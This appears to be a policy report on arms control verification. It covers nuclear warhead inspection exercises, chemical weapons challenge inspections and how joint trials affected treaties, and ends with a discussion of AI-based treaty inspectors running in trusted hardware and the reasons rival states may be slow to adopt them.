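If the inspectors measure the warhead with only one box, taking apart more of the others has limited benefit. Even if they open all nine others, a host who altered one box has a 1 in 10 chance that it was the one they used. They would do better to measure the warhead with two randomly chosen boxes and require both to show green. If they still open four others, the host's best chance of cheating undetected falls to about 3 percent.

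All of this assumes that the inspectors recognize an altered box when they open it. If they would notice the change only half the time, perhaps because it is inside a chip, their chance of catching a single altered box drops from 40 percent to 20 percent. Random choice also helps the host when the inspectors supply the equipment, because the host can pick boxes at random and search them for hidden memory or transmitters.

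Few trials have tested equipment supplied by the inspecting side at a real weapons site. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration*, by Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, describes one held in June 2022 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States, working together as the Quad, used a device that monitors sealed containers. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, had developed the device, and one of the other three countries handed it over to Y-12. A host that has the inspectors' equipment to itself for a safety check could alter it, so the partners wanted to find out how the plant's own security checks affected the inspectors' trust in the resulting data.

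### Seals, cameras and records

A measurement made through an information barrier only shows what is in a container at one moment. To know that the same material is still there the next day, inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the container has been and who could reach it.

In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors first searched the dismantling rooms with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, which made it harder to hide material behind shielding. They then sealed the places where someone could have slipped material out. After each stage of dismantling, they used the information barrier on the container that was supposed to hold the core and ordinary detectors on all the others. Those other containers could leave once the inspectors had found nothing radioactive in them.

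The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell if someone had replaced one. They brought glitter and mixed it into glue on each seal, where it set in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the patterns and later compared old and new pictures by flicking between them on their own computer, in an office outside the secure area.

This worked well as a method of comparison, but some of the seals started to peel off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The host still needed the tools it had covered with sheets, so the inspectors could not seal them, and a sheet might have hidden a shielded box. The host also had too few staff, and some inspectors had a chance to take measurements unsupervised.

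Even so, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that this is odd and suggest developing a way to measure confidence. They also note that the teams became friendlier during the week, which helps an inspection run smoothly but can make inspectors less alert.

Norwegian scientists had sometimes wondered if their British colleagues exaggerated the security problems. According to Plant, a more realistic exercise in Britain in December 2010 persuaded them that the problems were genuine. The following year Britain and the United States practiced monitoring a dismantling at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads, using a detailed mock-up with real nuclear material and simulated explosives. The two countries could go further than Britain and Norway because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange nuclear secrets,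 but that also makes their exercise a weaker guide to how rivals would manage.

### LETTERPRESS

The Quad's first joint exercise, LETTERPRESS, ran for two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*, the partners told a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting that it was the first multilateral exercise of its kind. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) explains that they wanted countries without nuclear weapons to help solve verification problems.

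Earlier British exercises had dealt with dismantling warheads. In LETTERPRESS, the players monitored warheads as the host withdrew them from deployment, a step that might come up sooner in real negotiations. They worked in the base's old weapons buildings, followed realistic handling rules and used the casings and containers of the WE177, a retired British nuclear bomb. Smartt and Marleau (2016) had listed seals and other custody technologies for the organizers to choose from.

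Participants spoke highly of the exercise. One senior Swede told Plant that no other two weeks had been as instructive. But by October 2019 the partners had given only general briefings and published no detailed report, so outsiders could not tell how well the equipment worked or how often the inspectors made mistakes. The partners had intended to repeat the exercise for other arms control staff, but Plant thought a repeat unlikely given the cost and Britain's small budget.

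### NuDiVe and the inspection that failed

NuDiVe's organizers were much more open. France and Germany ran this exercise at a research center in Jülich, Germany, for a partnership that the United States launched in 2015 among countries with and without nuclear weapons. They chose to rehearse the dismantling itself because inspectors can't watch it without seeing the weapon's design. The French organizers told NTI that the chain of custody therefore has to be broken for a while.

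The first NuDiVe exercise, in September 2019, focused on procedures and brought together people from 11 countries (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2020). The second, in April 2022, added more advanced equipment (*Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*). In the scenario, an invented country, Ipindovia, had promised to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. One team played Ipindovia's staff and another played the international inspectors. A source containing radioactive californium and barium imitated about 50 grams of plutonium.

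| Equipment | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through radiation detector | To catch at least 50 grams of lightly shielded plutonium leaving the area | No alarm when the containers declared free of plutonium left |
| Gamma-ray camera | To find radioactive material hidden in the walls or floor | Saved time, but staff processed an image on a computer that the two sides had only just declared trustworthy |
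| Radiation template | To check that an object is the same one that inspectors measured earlier | Worked, though the evaluators worried about who had looked after the instrument |
| Optical-fiber seal | To record any opening of the plutonium container | The terminal had problems, and staff fetched a spare that nobody had declared authenticated |
| Five video cameras | To watch the rooms and one another | One froze while staff were sealing the plutonium container |
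| File fingerprints | To show that nobody had altered photographs or video during transfer | The host plugged the inspectors' own unchecked storage device into the secure terminal |

The radiation template is an alternative to a barrier that checks for agreed properties. The instrument records an object's radiation pattern, keeps it secret, and later reports only whether another measurement matches. A file fingerprint is a short code, calculated by software from a file, that will almost certainly change if anybody alters the file. The inspectors can compare codes by phone or radio.

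The inspection went wrong on the fourth day, after the pretend dismantling. The teams were supposed to seal the plutonium container immediately, but they dealt with the empty containers first. The hosts then suggested moving the plutonium to an equipment room next door to seal it, because they wrongly believed they needed the video terminal there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had searched that room for radioactive material. Only one inspector was standing by the open container, among several hosts, when the camera froze.

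The inspectors said they could not confirm that all the plutonium was still there. They noted that a host leaning over the container might have taken something out, and that no one had checked the cart it stood on. The hosts were sure that nothing was missing. If they were right, an honest country had failed its inspection because of confusion. The inspectors did not accuse it of a breach, but in a real dispute a refusal to confirm could be nearly as damaging as a false alarm.

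Poor preparation was partly to blame. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting in advance, and several players were new to verification. The four evaluators recommended following the procedures strictly and appointing a controller who could step in. These changes would probably make future exercises run more smoothly, but if a controller corrects every mistake, the organizers will learn less about what happens without a controller.

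Neither the 2009 exercise nor NuDiVe 2022 is known to have included a host who secretly tried to steal material. Without staged thefts, it is impossible to say whether the British inspectors in 2009, who were confident despite peeling seals, judged better than the inspectors in Jülich, who were not confident after one hour went badly.

### Trial inspections at chemical sites

The Atomic Weapons Establishment got its first real experience of verification from chemical weapons. In the late 1980s, negotiators in Geneva were working on challenge inspections, which would let one country demand a search of a suspicious site in another. According to Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), the negotiators had originally thought of these inspections as a rather dramatic last resort. The inspections worried military establishments because a site might be full of secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

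The British government therefore sent practice inspectors to its own military sites, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). It wanted to know whether it could prove its innocence and still protect its secrets (Hansard, 1990). The Atomic Weapons Establishment took part in one such inspection. Britain presented its results in Geneva in July 1990, reported on two joint inspections with Germany in February 1991, and presented results from civilian chemical plants that June (CBW Events, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*). Canada and India also submitted reports on trial inspections to the Conference on Disarmament in 1990, followed by New Zealand in 1991 and Australia in 1992.

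These countries were practicing managed access, in which the host lets inspectors into a sensitive place but controls what they can see and do there. The West German plant that hid its customers' names in 1989 used a simple form of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, contains detailed rules on managed access. During a challenge inspection, a host may put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present, much like an information barrier. It may ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

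Managed access suits chemical inspections because inspectors mostly don't need to see the host's secrets. Someone looking for nerve gas at a weapons laboratory doesn't need to see the warheads, so the host can cover them. But an inspector verifying a warhead needs evidence from the secret object itself. The host can still cover the tools and escort the visitors, but the two sides also need an instrument they both trust.

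The convention's ordinary inspections soon became routine. Inspectors carried out more than 1,200 in over 50 countries in the first five years, according to *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Manley, 2002). In the early years, governments accused one another of breaking the convention but did not request a challenge inspection, so the procedure that Britain had rehearsed at its military sites remained untested in a real dispute.

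### How do inspectors know it is a warhead?

The inspectors in Norway were fairly sure that they had followed the same object from start to finish, but they could not be sure that it was an Odin bomb. A green light meant only that the container held radioactive material of the declared kind. A host could put some plutonium in an old bomb casing, let inspectors watch its destruction and keep the real bomb.

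Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem". They planned to add tests of the plutonium's grade and mass, but expected that such a barrier would only ever show that an object was consistent with a weapon. In 2009 the inspectors also looked at the bomb's outer casing and at edited documents about its history. The host had written the documents, so they were of limited value without supporting measurements.

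A radiation template is useful only if it was recorded from a genuine warhead. Inspectors might choose that warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defense. Starting with deployed weapons, as LETTERPRESS did, could help, but only if the inspectors can follow the warhead from the missile to the dismantling plant.

No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, let inspectors use fairly crude radiation detectors, but only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The Trilateral Initiative's draft agreement is also unused, although Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that it could still serve as a basis for new agreements.

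Checking that weapons are absent avoids most of the difficulty, because a detector that finds nothing has no design secrets to reveal. UNIDIR tried this approach in March 2023 at Menzingen, Switzerland, where inspectors checked that a site held no nuclear weapons. They found buildings missing from the host's map and disputed its claim that several others were unsuitable for storing weapons, according to Open Nuclear Network (2023). They then chose two storage bunkers to examine. This approach can show that a bunker is empty, but not what became of the warheads that used to be there.

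## Did joint trials bring agreements forward?

The warhead trials produced working instruments, but no treaty uses them. The yield experiment of 1988 and the first Open Skies flight each preceded an agreement by about two years. The table compares these cases with others, including a treaty that introduced intrusive inspections without a joint trial.

| Case | Problem recognized | First trial | Agreement | In force | Regular use |
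|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on nuclear test yields | 1974 | 1988 | 1974 treaty, 1990 protocol | 1990 | American crews never measured a Soviet test under it |
| Seismic network for a complete test ban | 1958 | 1984 | 1996 | Not in force | Stations already send data |
| Open Skies flights | 1955, revived 1989 | 1990 | 1992 | 2002 | 2002 |
| Chemical weapons inspections | 1984 | By 1989 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 |
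| Cuts in long-range nuclear weapons (START) | 1979 | Trial measures agreed in 1989 | 1991 | 1994 | 1995 |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1981 | None | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 |
| Nuclear cruise missiles at sea | 1987 | 1989 | None with verification | None | None |
| Warhead material behind an information barrier | 1996 | 2009 | None | None | None |

The dates in the first column are partly a matter of judgment. The INF date is the year talks opened, and the chemical weapons date is the year the United States proposed a draft treaty with short-notice inspections. The START date, 1979, is the year of a joint statement that further limits might need "cooperative measures" to help each side's own satellites and sensors. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, quote the statement in their history of Soviet policy.

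In three cases governments reached an agreement about two years after the first trial. The chemical weapons treaty took four years and the comprehensive test ban twelve. Most of these intervals are short compared with the waits before the trials, which lasted 5 to 35 years. But this may be because governments hold official trials once they are already close to agreeing. The seismic experts held their first trial without waiting for treaty negotiations, and they had the longest interval before an agreement.

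Eight cases is also a very small sample. Five of them took place between 1987 and 1992 with the United States and the Soviet Union as the main rivals, so they are closer to one episode than to five independent ones. All eight left good records, whereas trials that a government refused, or that officials abandoned at the planning stage, are much harder to find.

### What the trials contributed

The yield experiment ended a deadlock by letting the two countries exchange calibration data before ratification. The data appear to have changed official estimates. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) explains that American experts had lowered their estimates of Soviet yields because they had learned more about Soviet geology, improved their methods and calibrated their seismic work against on-site measurements.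 The public report does not name the 1988 experiment, but that experiment almost certainly supplied the on-site measurements, since no foreign crew had measured a Soviet weapon test on site before.

The experiment also helped negotiators write the rules. The 1990 protocol defines a "standard" test, lists the equipment inspectors may bring and requires devices that stop instruments from collecting too much data. The crews had faced similar problems with the bomb's container and the cable recorders in 1988.

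Trials can also train people for later agreements. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the chemical weapons experiment agreed in 1989 gave the American inspection agency valuable experience for a later agreement with Moscow on destroying such weapons, but helped only "to some extent" with the worldwide convention.

Early technical work may also make approval easier. Drawing on experience with the ratification of three arms control treaties, David Hafemeister concluded that technical issues become much less politicized at the end if officials present them early.

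### The Senate and the 150-kiloton limit

The White House (1989) said the United States had not ratified the two testing treaties because they "were not verifiable in their original form". If that was the real obstacle, the experiment should have made a difference when the Senate considered the treaties in 1990.

Joint trials apparently did bring an agreement forward. The Senate committee concluded that American monitoring, together with the new protocols, was sufficient to check the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet Union might still exceed the limit slightly without the United States being certain. But disguising a 300-kiloton test would require secretly digging an enormous cavity, which would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The committee also ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976, though it could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had broken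 the limit slightly a few times.

The committee's chairman, David Boren (1990), told the Senate that the committee wanted conditions on protection against spying by Soviet inspectors and on the Senate's say over changes to the protocol. These were its main remaining worries, and they had little to do with accuracy. The government had not finished a full assessment of the spying risk, although Soviet teams had worked in Nevada two years earlier. Boren dropped his own demand for a condition on spying after President Bush's national security adviser promised to protect vulnerable programs. He also said that a delay could make the United States miss a chance to monitor a Soviet test.

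Participants give the experiment more credit. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled that the teams built trust step by step. *Joint Verification Experiment*, the online history that quotes him, says these steps "made possible" the ratification. Avrorin is a good source on how the scientists got on, but he could not know how senators would have voted without the experiment.

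Other causes also contributed. The two governments had chosen ratification as a goal before they approved the experiment. In September 1987, they announced that their talks would first produce verification measures that would allow it. The limit had also become less important militarily. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the United States had tested its next generation of large warheads before 1976 and assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. More accurate missiles had since reduced the value of high yields. Senate leaders also agreed in advance to allow no amendments to a resolution that endorsed both continued testing and talks on a complete ban, so senators on either side of that dispute could support it.

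The experiment probably made it easier for an administration that had called the treaties unverifiable to change its position. In May 1988, before either explosion, the Office of Technology Assessment had offered similar reassurance about seismic monitoring, and officials had rejected it. Joint data may have been harder to dismiss. But the protocol also gave the United States the right to use CORRTEX, the on-site method it had wanted, and the public record does not show whether the measurements or that concession mattered more.

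### Gorbachev's change of policy

A rival explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev's new foreign policy made both the trials and the agreements possible. Kokeyev and Androsov, who worked at the Soviet foreign ministry, call the change after 1985 a "revolution". Before then, Moscow was willing to accept on-site inspection only as part of complete disarmament. In January 1986, it said it was ready for such inspections, and later that year it accepted them in an agreement on military activities in Europe.

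Kokeyev and Androsov had an obvious reason to praise their government's policy, but they also criticize its past policy. They think the Soviet Union could have accepted stronger verification in the 1970s, once its nuclear forces matched America's. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions already gave each side some access to the other's explosion sites. The Soviet refusal was therefore not quite absolute, and the first exception did not require a joint experiment.

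Some intrusive treaties succeeded without a trial, and some successful trials led to no agreement, as we would expect if the policy change was the main cause.

The INF Treaty of December 1987 is the clearest example of a treaty reached without a joint trial. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range, and to let inspectors into each other's bases and factories. They settled many doubts on paper. The United States sent 17 questions about verification and accepted most of the answers. When American officials worried that the banned SS-20 missile resembled the permitted SS-25, the Soviet side sent pictures and diagrams of both. Inspectors visited sites and discussed procedures before official inspections began on July 1, 1988. By mid-September 1989, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,259 missiles, or 68 percent of its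 total, and the United States 375, or 44 percent.

However, the INF Treaty was relatively easy to monitor. It banned the missiles altogether, so inspectors mostly had to recognize and count large objects. They did not have to decide whether a reading of 155 meant the true figure was above 150. The parties also had not agreed on a permanent document on inspection equipment when the treaty took effect, so their joint commission applied rules temporarily while negotiators worked on one. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection without a joint experiment, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so when they dispute the accuracy of the instruments.

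### START

START is a closer test of whether trials help, because the two governments agreed to try out some monitoring while still negotiating. President Bush proposed this in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva*, the administration had the Senate in mind, where many suspected the Soviet Union might cheat on the INF Treaty. "We don't want a START treaty dead on arrival on Capitol Hill," said Ronald Lehman, director of the US arms control agency. Critics feared the trial measures would distract negotiators from harder problems, but a White House spokesman said the measures were not a condition for the treaty.

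The foreign ministers signed the *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* that September in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They also signed an agreement to announce large exercises of strategic forces, and left other measures for further study in Geneva.

During the same meeting, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the demand that START depend on limits to American missile defenses. This appeared to remove the most important obstacle to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. The trial measures had not yet begun, so they cannot have caused the concession. They may have helped with details in the 22 months that remained before the two presidents signed the treaty, but any such effect is hard to separate from that of the concession.

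### Successful trials without a treaty

For cruise missiles at sea, by contrast, Kokeyev and Androsov report that the Soviet government proposed an official joint experiment on finding nuclear weapons aboard ships, and the United States refused. Scientists then held their own experiment on the cruiser Slava in 1989. Kokeyev and Androsov write that it confirmed remote detection of nuclear weapons on submarines, but this overstates the result, since the Slava was a surface ship. Even a perfect detector would not have overcome the US Navy's objection to Soviet inspectors aboard its vessels.

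The instruments for warheads have not led to an agreement so far either. The governments behind the Trilateral Initiative lost interest before their experts finished, and a working demonstration seven years later did not revive it.

Gorbachev's policy therefore better explains why so many trials and treaties came so close together, but it does not fully explain their timing. Moscow was proposing experiments at both countries' test sites by April 1987, yet the yield protocol took three more years. Much of the remaining disagreement was about which method to use, and an experiment could help resolve that.

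### How much verification is enough?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued for decades that this kind of question has no purely technical answer. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) examined why governments agreed on verification for some treaties and not others. She found that they agreed when the most influential people in each country wanted the treaty and thought workable verification would have acceptable drawbacks. Opponents could use real technical difficulties to block agreement.

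In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) traces how American verification standards changed. In the first nuclear decade, Washington insisted that intrusive inspections prove effective before any limits began. In the 1960s, strategists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, proposed a looser test, under which verification was "adequate" if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm to national security. The Reagan administration was more suspicious of Soviet intentions and thought the United States needed superior forces.

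The yield dispute fits her argument well. Presidents Nixon and Ford accepted seismic estimates with an error factor of 2. They reasoned that sustained cheating would be detected and that an occasional larger test would bring little military advantage. Reagan's officials rejected the same error factor, even though seismology had since improved. Measuring the error factor in a test does not determine how much a 200-kiloton explosion would harm American security. Before the 1990 vote, the Senate committee asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff what level of evasion would be militarily significant.

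The late-1970s talks on a complete test ban had a similar problem. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the United States proposed ten special seismic stations on its own territory and ten in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also wanted ten on British territories, including places where nuclear weapons were tested, but Britain and the United States offered one in England. The talks stalled and ended in November 1980. This account gives only the Soviet side, but the dispute was at least partly about equal treatment, which no seismic experiment could have settled.

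Evidence can rule out some positions even if it leaves several others open, so taking Gallagher's argument to mean that evidence is irrelevant would go too far. For example, it became harder to accuse Moscow of large violations as American government experts lowered their estimates of Soviet yields.

### More testing as a way to delay

If nobody agrees how much experimentation is enough, opponents of a treaty can always ask for more. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, described such a strategy in 1988, saying that the "more time wasted on discussions and experimentation" with methods irrelevant to a complete test ban, the easier it would be to resist one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped an appearance of progress would draw attention away from supporters of a ban. When Bush sent the two treaties to the Senate in 1990, he said that further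 limits would have to wait for a period of implementation, but he did not say how long that period would last.

The 1988 experiment may therefore have brought one agreement forward while helping officials put off another. Van der Vink and Paine think the delaying strategy worked. It is hard to say how long it delayed a complete ban, because the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed one anyway and would probably have found other reasons to wait.

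The parties could decide before a trial what result would be good enough. Daley suggests that they first agree on the kinds of cheating to test for, then publish who paid for the work, have independent teams repeat it, and report the uncertainty. Any demand for more access would have to be based on tested evidence.

Senator John Glenn made a related proposal in a statement attached to the committee's report, crediting the seismologists Paul Richards and Allan Lindh. The two countries would first lower the limit to about 15 kilotons, then reduce it in stages to one kiloton and eventually to zero. Before each step, they would have to demonstrate that they could monitor the next limit. Each trial would therefore have a clear purpose, unlike Bush's open-ended waiting period. But Glenn didn't specify what would count as a successful demonstration, so an opponent could still have called any demonstration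 inadequate.

If the two governments had agreed in 1987 to accept any method with an error factor of 1.5 or better, American officials could not have insisted on 1.3 without openly changing the terms. The experiment would also have needed many more explosions to show whether a method met that standard.

Fixed criteria would limit such moves but not prevent them, because opponents can argue over the criteria before the trial and a new government can reject what its predecessor accepted. Sometimes new evidence, like that from the American explosions of 1958, is a good reason to change the criteria.

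### Which delays can a trial remove?

A trial can shorten arguments about what an instrument measures and what it reveals. It also lets engineers draft rules and train crews while diplomats are still trying to resolve other issues. The second benefit may be fairly small. INF inspectors began work less than seven months after the treaty was signed, without a joint experiment, so earlier practice could have saved them at most a few months. Earlier practice might save more time when the instruments are new, as it did for Open Skies, whose members needed years to agree on how to test cameras.

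Trials also depend on political relations. In 1979, the United States proposed an American seismic station at the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the United States had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and decided that it could not supply the equipment.

If two states have no common interest in a limit, better measurements will not create one. A trial may also confirm the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the access that would reassure one side would endanger the other. The parties would then at least know that they needed a different method or a different agreement.

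Many of the longest delays came after signature. The last ratifications Open Skies needed came nearly ten years after it was signed. START took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, of the American inspection agency, explained that four successor states had to take over the treaty, and that it could take effect only after Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

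The complete test ban has taken longest. President Clinton signed it on September 24, 1996, after two decades of shared seismic work. The Congressional Record's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* contains the resolution of ratification that the Senate rejected in 1999. Senators argued about whether the United States could verify the ban, whether it could keep its own weapons reliable without testing, and whether the ban would stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Seismic trials could help only with verification. The treaty also cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China.

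## Why might rival states be slow to adopt AI-based verification?

Members of the Open Skies Treaty took years to agree on how to test cameras, even though engineers in every country knew how cameras work. AI systems could soon do some of the work of inspectors, but governments will find them harder to check than cameras. Rivals may therefore wait a long time before relying on an AI tool that already works, a delay called the tool's adoption lag.

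### Two meanings of "AI verification"

"AI verification" usually means checking claims about AI, as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). For example, a government might want to know whether a rival has trained a larger model than an agreement allows. Compute verification is the part that checks how a state uses its AI chips and data centers.

In AI-based verification, an AI system helps collect, examine or judge evidence, whatever the agreement is about. It might compare photographs of missile bases or read a chemical plant's records. Compute verification doesn't have to involve AI, since inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters themselves.

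An AI system could help verify AI development. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. An AI system could search a data center's records for an undeclared run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes capturing evidence of every pass of data through a model, including when and on which chip it took place, which would produce more records than people could read by hand.

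Daley also points out that AI can help a state cheat, and that more efficient training methods could let a permitted run produce the kind of model the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Progress in verifying limits on AI may not help much with using AI to verify agreements, or vice versa. A reliable way to count a rival's chips would not make that rival more willing to let an AI system read its files. Even if governments trusted an AI system to read their files, they would still have to decide what to limit. Inspectors could measure a missile under the INF Treaty, but Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that confirming how a model will behave is a different kind of task.

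### How an AI inspector would work

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss "automated arms inspection" on the podcast of the research organization Forethought. The two sides would jointly appoint an AI inspector to examine the host's confidential material, report its conclusions and whether it had been able to see enough, and then delete the material.

If the inspecting side wants to know whether a data center has carried out an undeclared training run, the two sides first agree on the questions. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both parties sign a plan, and neither can widen it unless the other signs again. *Auditor in a box* describes a working version of such a scheme, in which the plan sets out the inputs, every instruction to the AI model and the permitted outputs. The paper's main example is commercial. An AI company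 wants to check customers' conversations for misuse, and the customers want proof that it isn't looking for anything else.

The host then gives the inspector access to its files. In a system described in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), the host first signs a list of fingerprints of all the files, so it can't swap one during the inspection without detection. The inspector can list, search and read the files, but the host limits the number of requests per question, perhaps to 50.

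The examination takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor designed to keep the computer's owner from seeing or changing its contents. The chip signs a statement identifying the software inside, so both sides can confirm it is the software they agreed on.

Rowstron's inspector can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks everything else. Each answer therefore reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A session of *K* questions reveals at most 2*K* bits, so forty questions could reveal up to 80 bits, about as much as ten characters of ordinary text.

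Finally, the inspector loses its working memory. Rowstron's system keeps a log of what the inspector read and how it reasoned, but encrypts the log so only the host can open it.

An inspector will sometimes raise a false alarm. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeal, in which the host submits more evidence or suggests another question, and the inspector considers the appeal under rules both sides have signed. A dishonest host could keep filing appeals until one succeeded, so a public ledger would record every failed attempt.

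### Would human inspectors be better?

Human inspectors remember what they see, and the host can't check what they tell their government afterward. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software is safer because programmers can design it not to store or transmit anything beyond what the job requires. Both sides can also inspect every byte of the code.

This argument works well for ordinary code, but only partly for an AI inspector. The model inside it consists of billions of numbers, which both sides can copy but neither can read like a list of rules. They can check the filter that limits the answers, but they can't check in the same way how the model reaches an answer.

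AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for sending human auditors into American and Chinese AI companies. Most of these companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Auditors with access to these records would probably catch many violations, but they would also learn a great deal about a rival's most valuable research. Coe and Vaynman expect a host to refuse that kind of access.

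Verification with an AI inspector would still need people. The AI can show that the records it received contain no undeclared run, but the host might have done one on another machine. *Auditor in a box* suggests that human auditors return periodically to confirm that the automated check is still connected to the real system.

### Acting alone and acting together

A shared AI inspector is useless until both sides accept it, so rival states may adopt one more slowly than AI systems for cyberattacks, which a government can use without anyone's permission.

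A shared AI inspector requires both rival states to adopt it, while a dangerous AI capability can come into use when only one does. Suppose each of two governments has a 50 percent chance of adopting a new AI technology this year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one adopts it is 75 percent, but the chance that both do is only 25 percent. Real governments react to each other, so the gap could be smaller, but it disappears only if they always make the same choice.

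However, a lot of AI-based monitoring doesn't need the other state's consent. A state can use AI to search satellite images for data centers, or to track electricity use and chip shipments. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, predicts that states will monitor some power use, chips and cloud services on their own. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing unilaterally. Governments could adopt such tools quickly because each only has to satisfy itself.

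Harack and colleagues expect these methods to show the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but not to give reliable, detailed knowledge of what its computers are doing. The choice between distant seismic stations and on-site measurement with CORRTEX was similar. A rival can also dispute data it had no part in collecting, as the Americans discovered in 1959.

The need for both states to accept the technology slows only AI-based verification that requires access to the host's own material, but that is where an AI inspector would add the most to what states can already learn from outside.

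### Five stages of delay

A laboratory prototype must go through several stages before rival states can rely on it. The stages can overlap, and a failure at one can send the tool back to an earlier one.

| Stage | When it ends | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A version works under realistic conditions | Few specialists and little money |
| Each side's own assurance | Each government's experts accept the tool | Possible weaknesses that a rival's spies could exploit |
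| Mutual assurance | Both sides trust the same copy in the place where it will run | Whoever supplies the equipment could have altered it |
| Negotiation and approval | Governments accept binding rules | Disagreement over the limit itself and how much doubt to tolerate |
| Installation | The tool covers the sites in the agreement | Making and fitting equipment, and finding computers outside the system |

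Commercial demand should help get the technology built. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists a Microsoft service that hides customers' data from the company running the AI model, and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. But few people are adapting such technology for treaties. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of talent and funding, and reports finding essentially no treaty-oriented AI verification community in mainland China. If American researchers build the tools alone, Chinese officials may see them as American tools, much as Soviet officials saw CORRTEX. IFP has proposed a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, and wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

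A government's own experts may take longer to satisfy than commercial customers. Harack thinks current secure hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, because it wasn't designed to. Limiting the speed of the network cable is a cruder protection. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a slow enough cable prevents a large theft of data even if the software fails.

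Mutual assurance is harder because the statement identifying the software depends on a signature from the chip's manufacturer. If the chip comes from an American company, China has to trust that company or find another way to check the chip. Harack suggests solving this with a neutral data center that both sides oversee. They would still have to agree on its equipment and guard it together.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* rejects the idea of a "trustless" system, because the parties must still trust the initial declarations, the rules for classifying evidence and whoever settles disputes. The parties must also want a limit, and Daley notes that a country that expects its lead in AI to be decisive has little reason to give its rival early warning.

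Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that requires installing special hardware in data centers and setting up a jointly verified center. They think states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but this estimate is about technical feasibility, and a long negotiation could add years. Installation can also create new ways to cheat. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that if monitored computers are much less convenient to use, both honest and forbidden work will move to computers outside the system.

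### What makes AI harder to trust than a cable or camera?

Problems in AI models are harder to find and fix through physical inspection than problems in older monitoring equipment. Cables and cameras can also give misleading results, but engineers could limit the size of a bomb's container or search an aircraft for hidden sensors.

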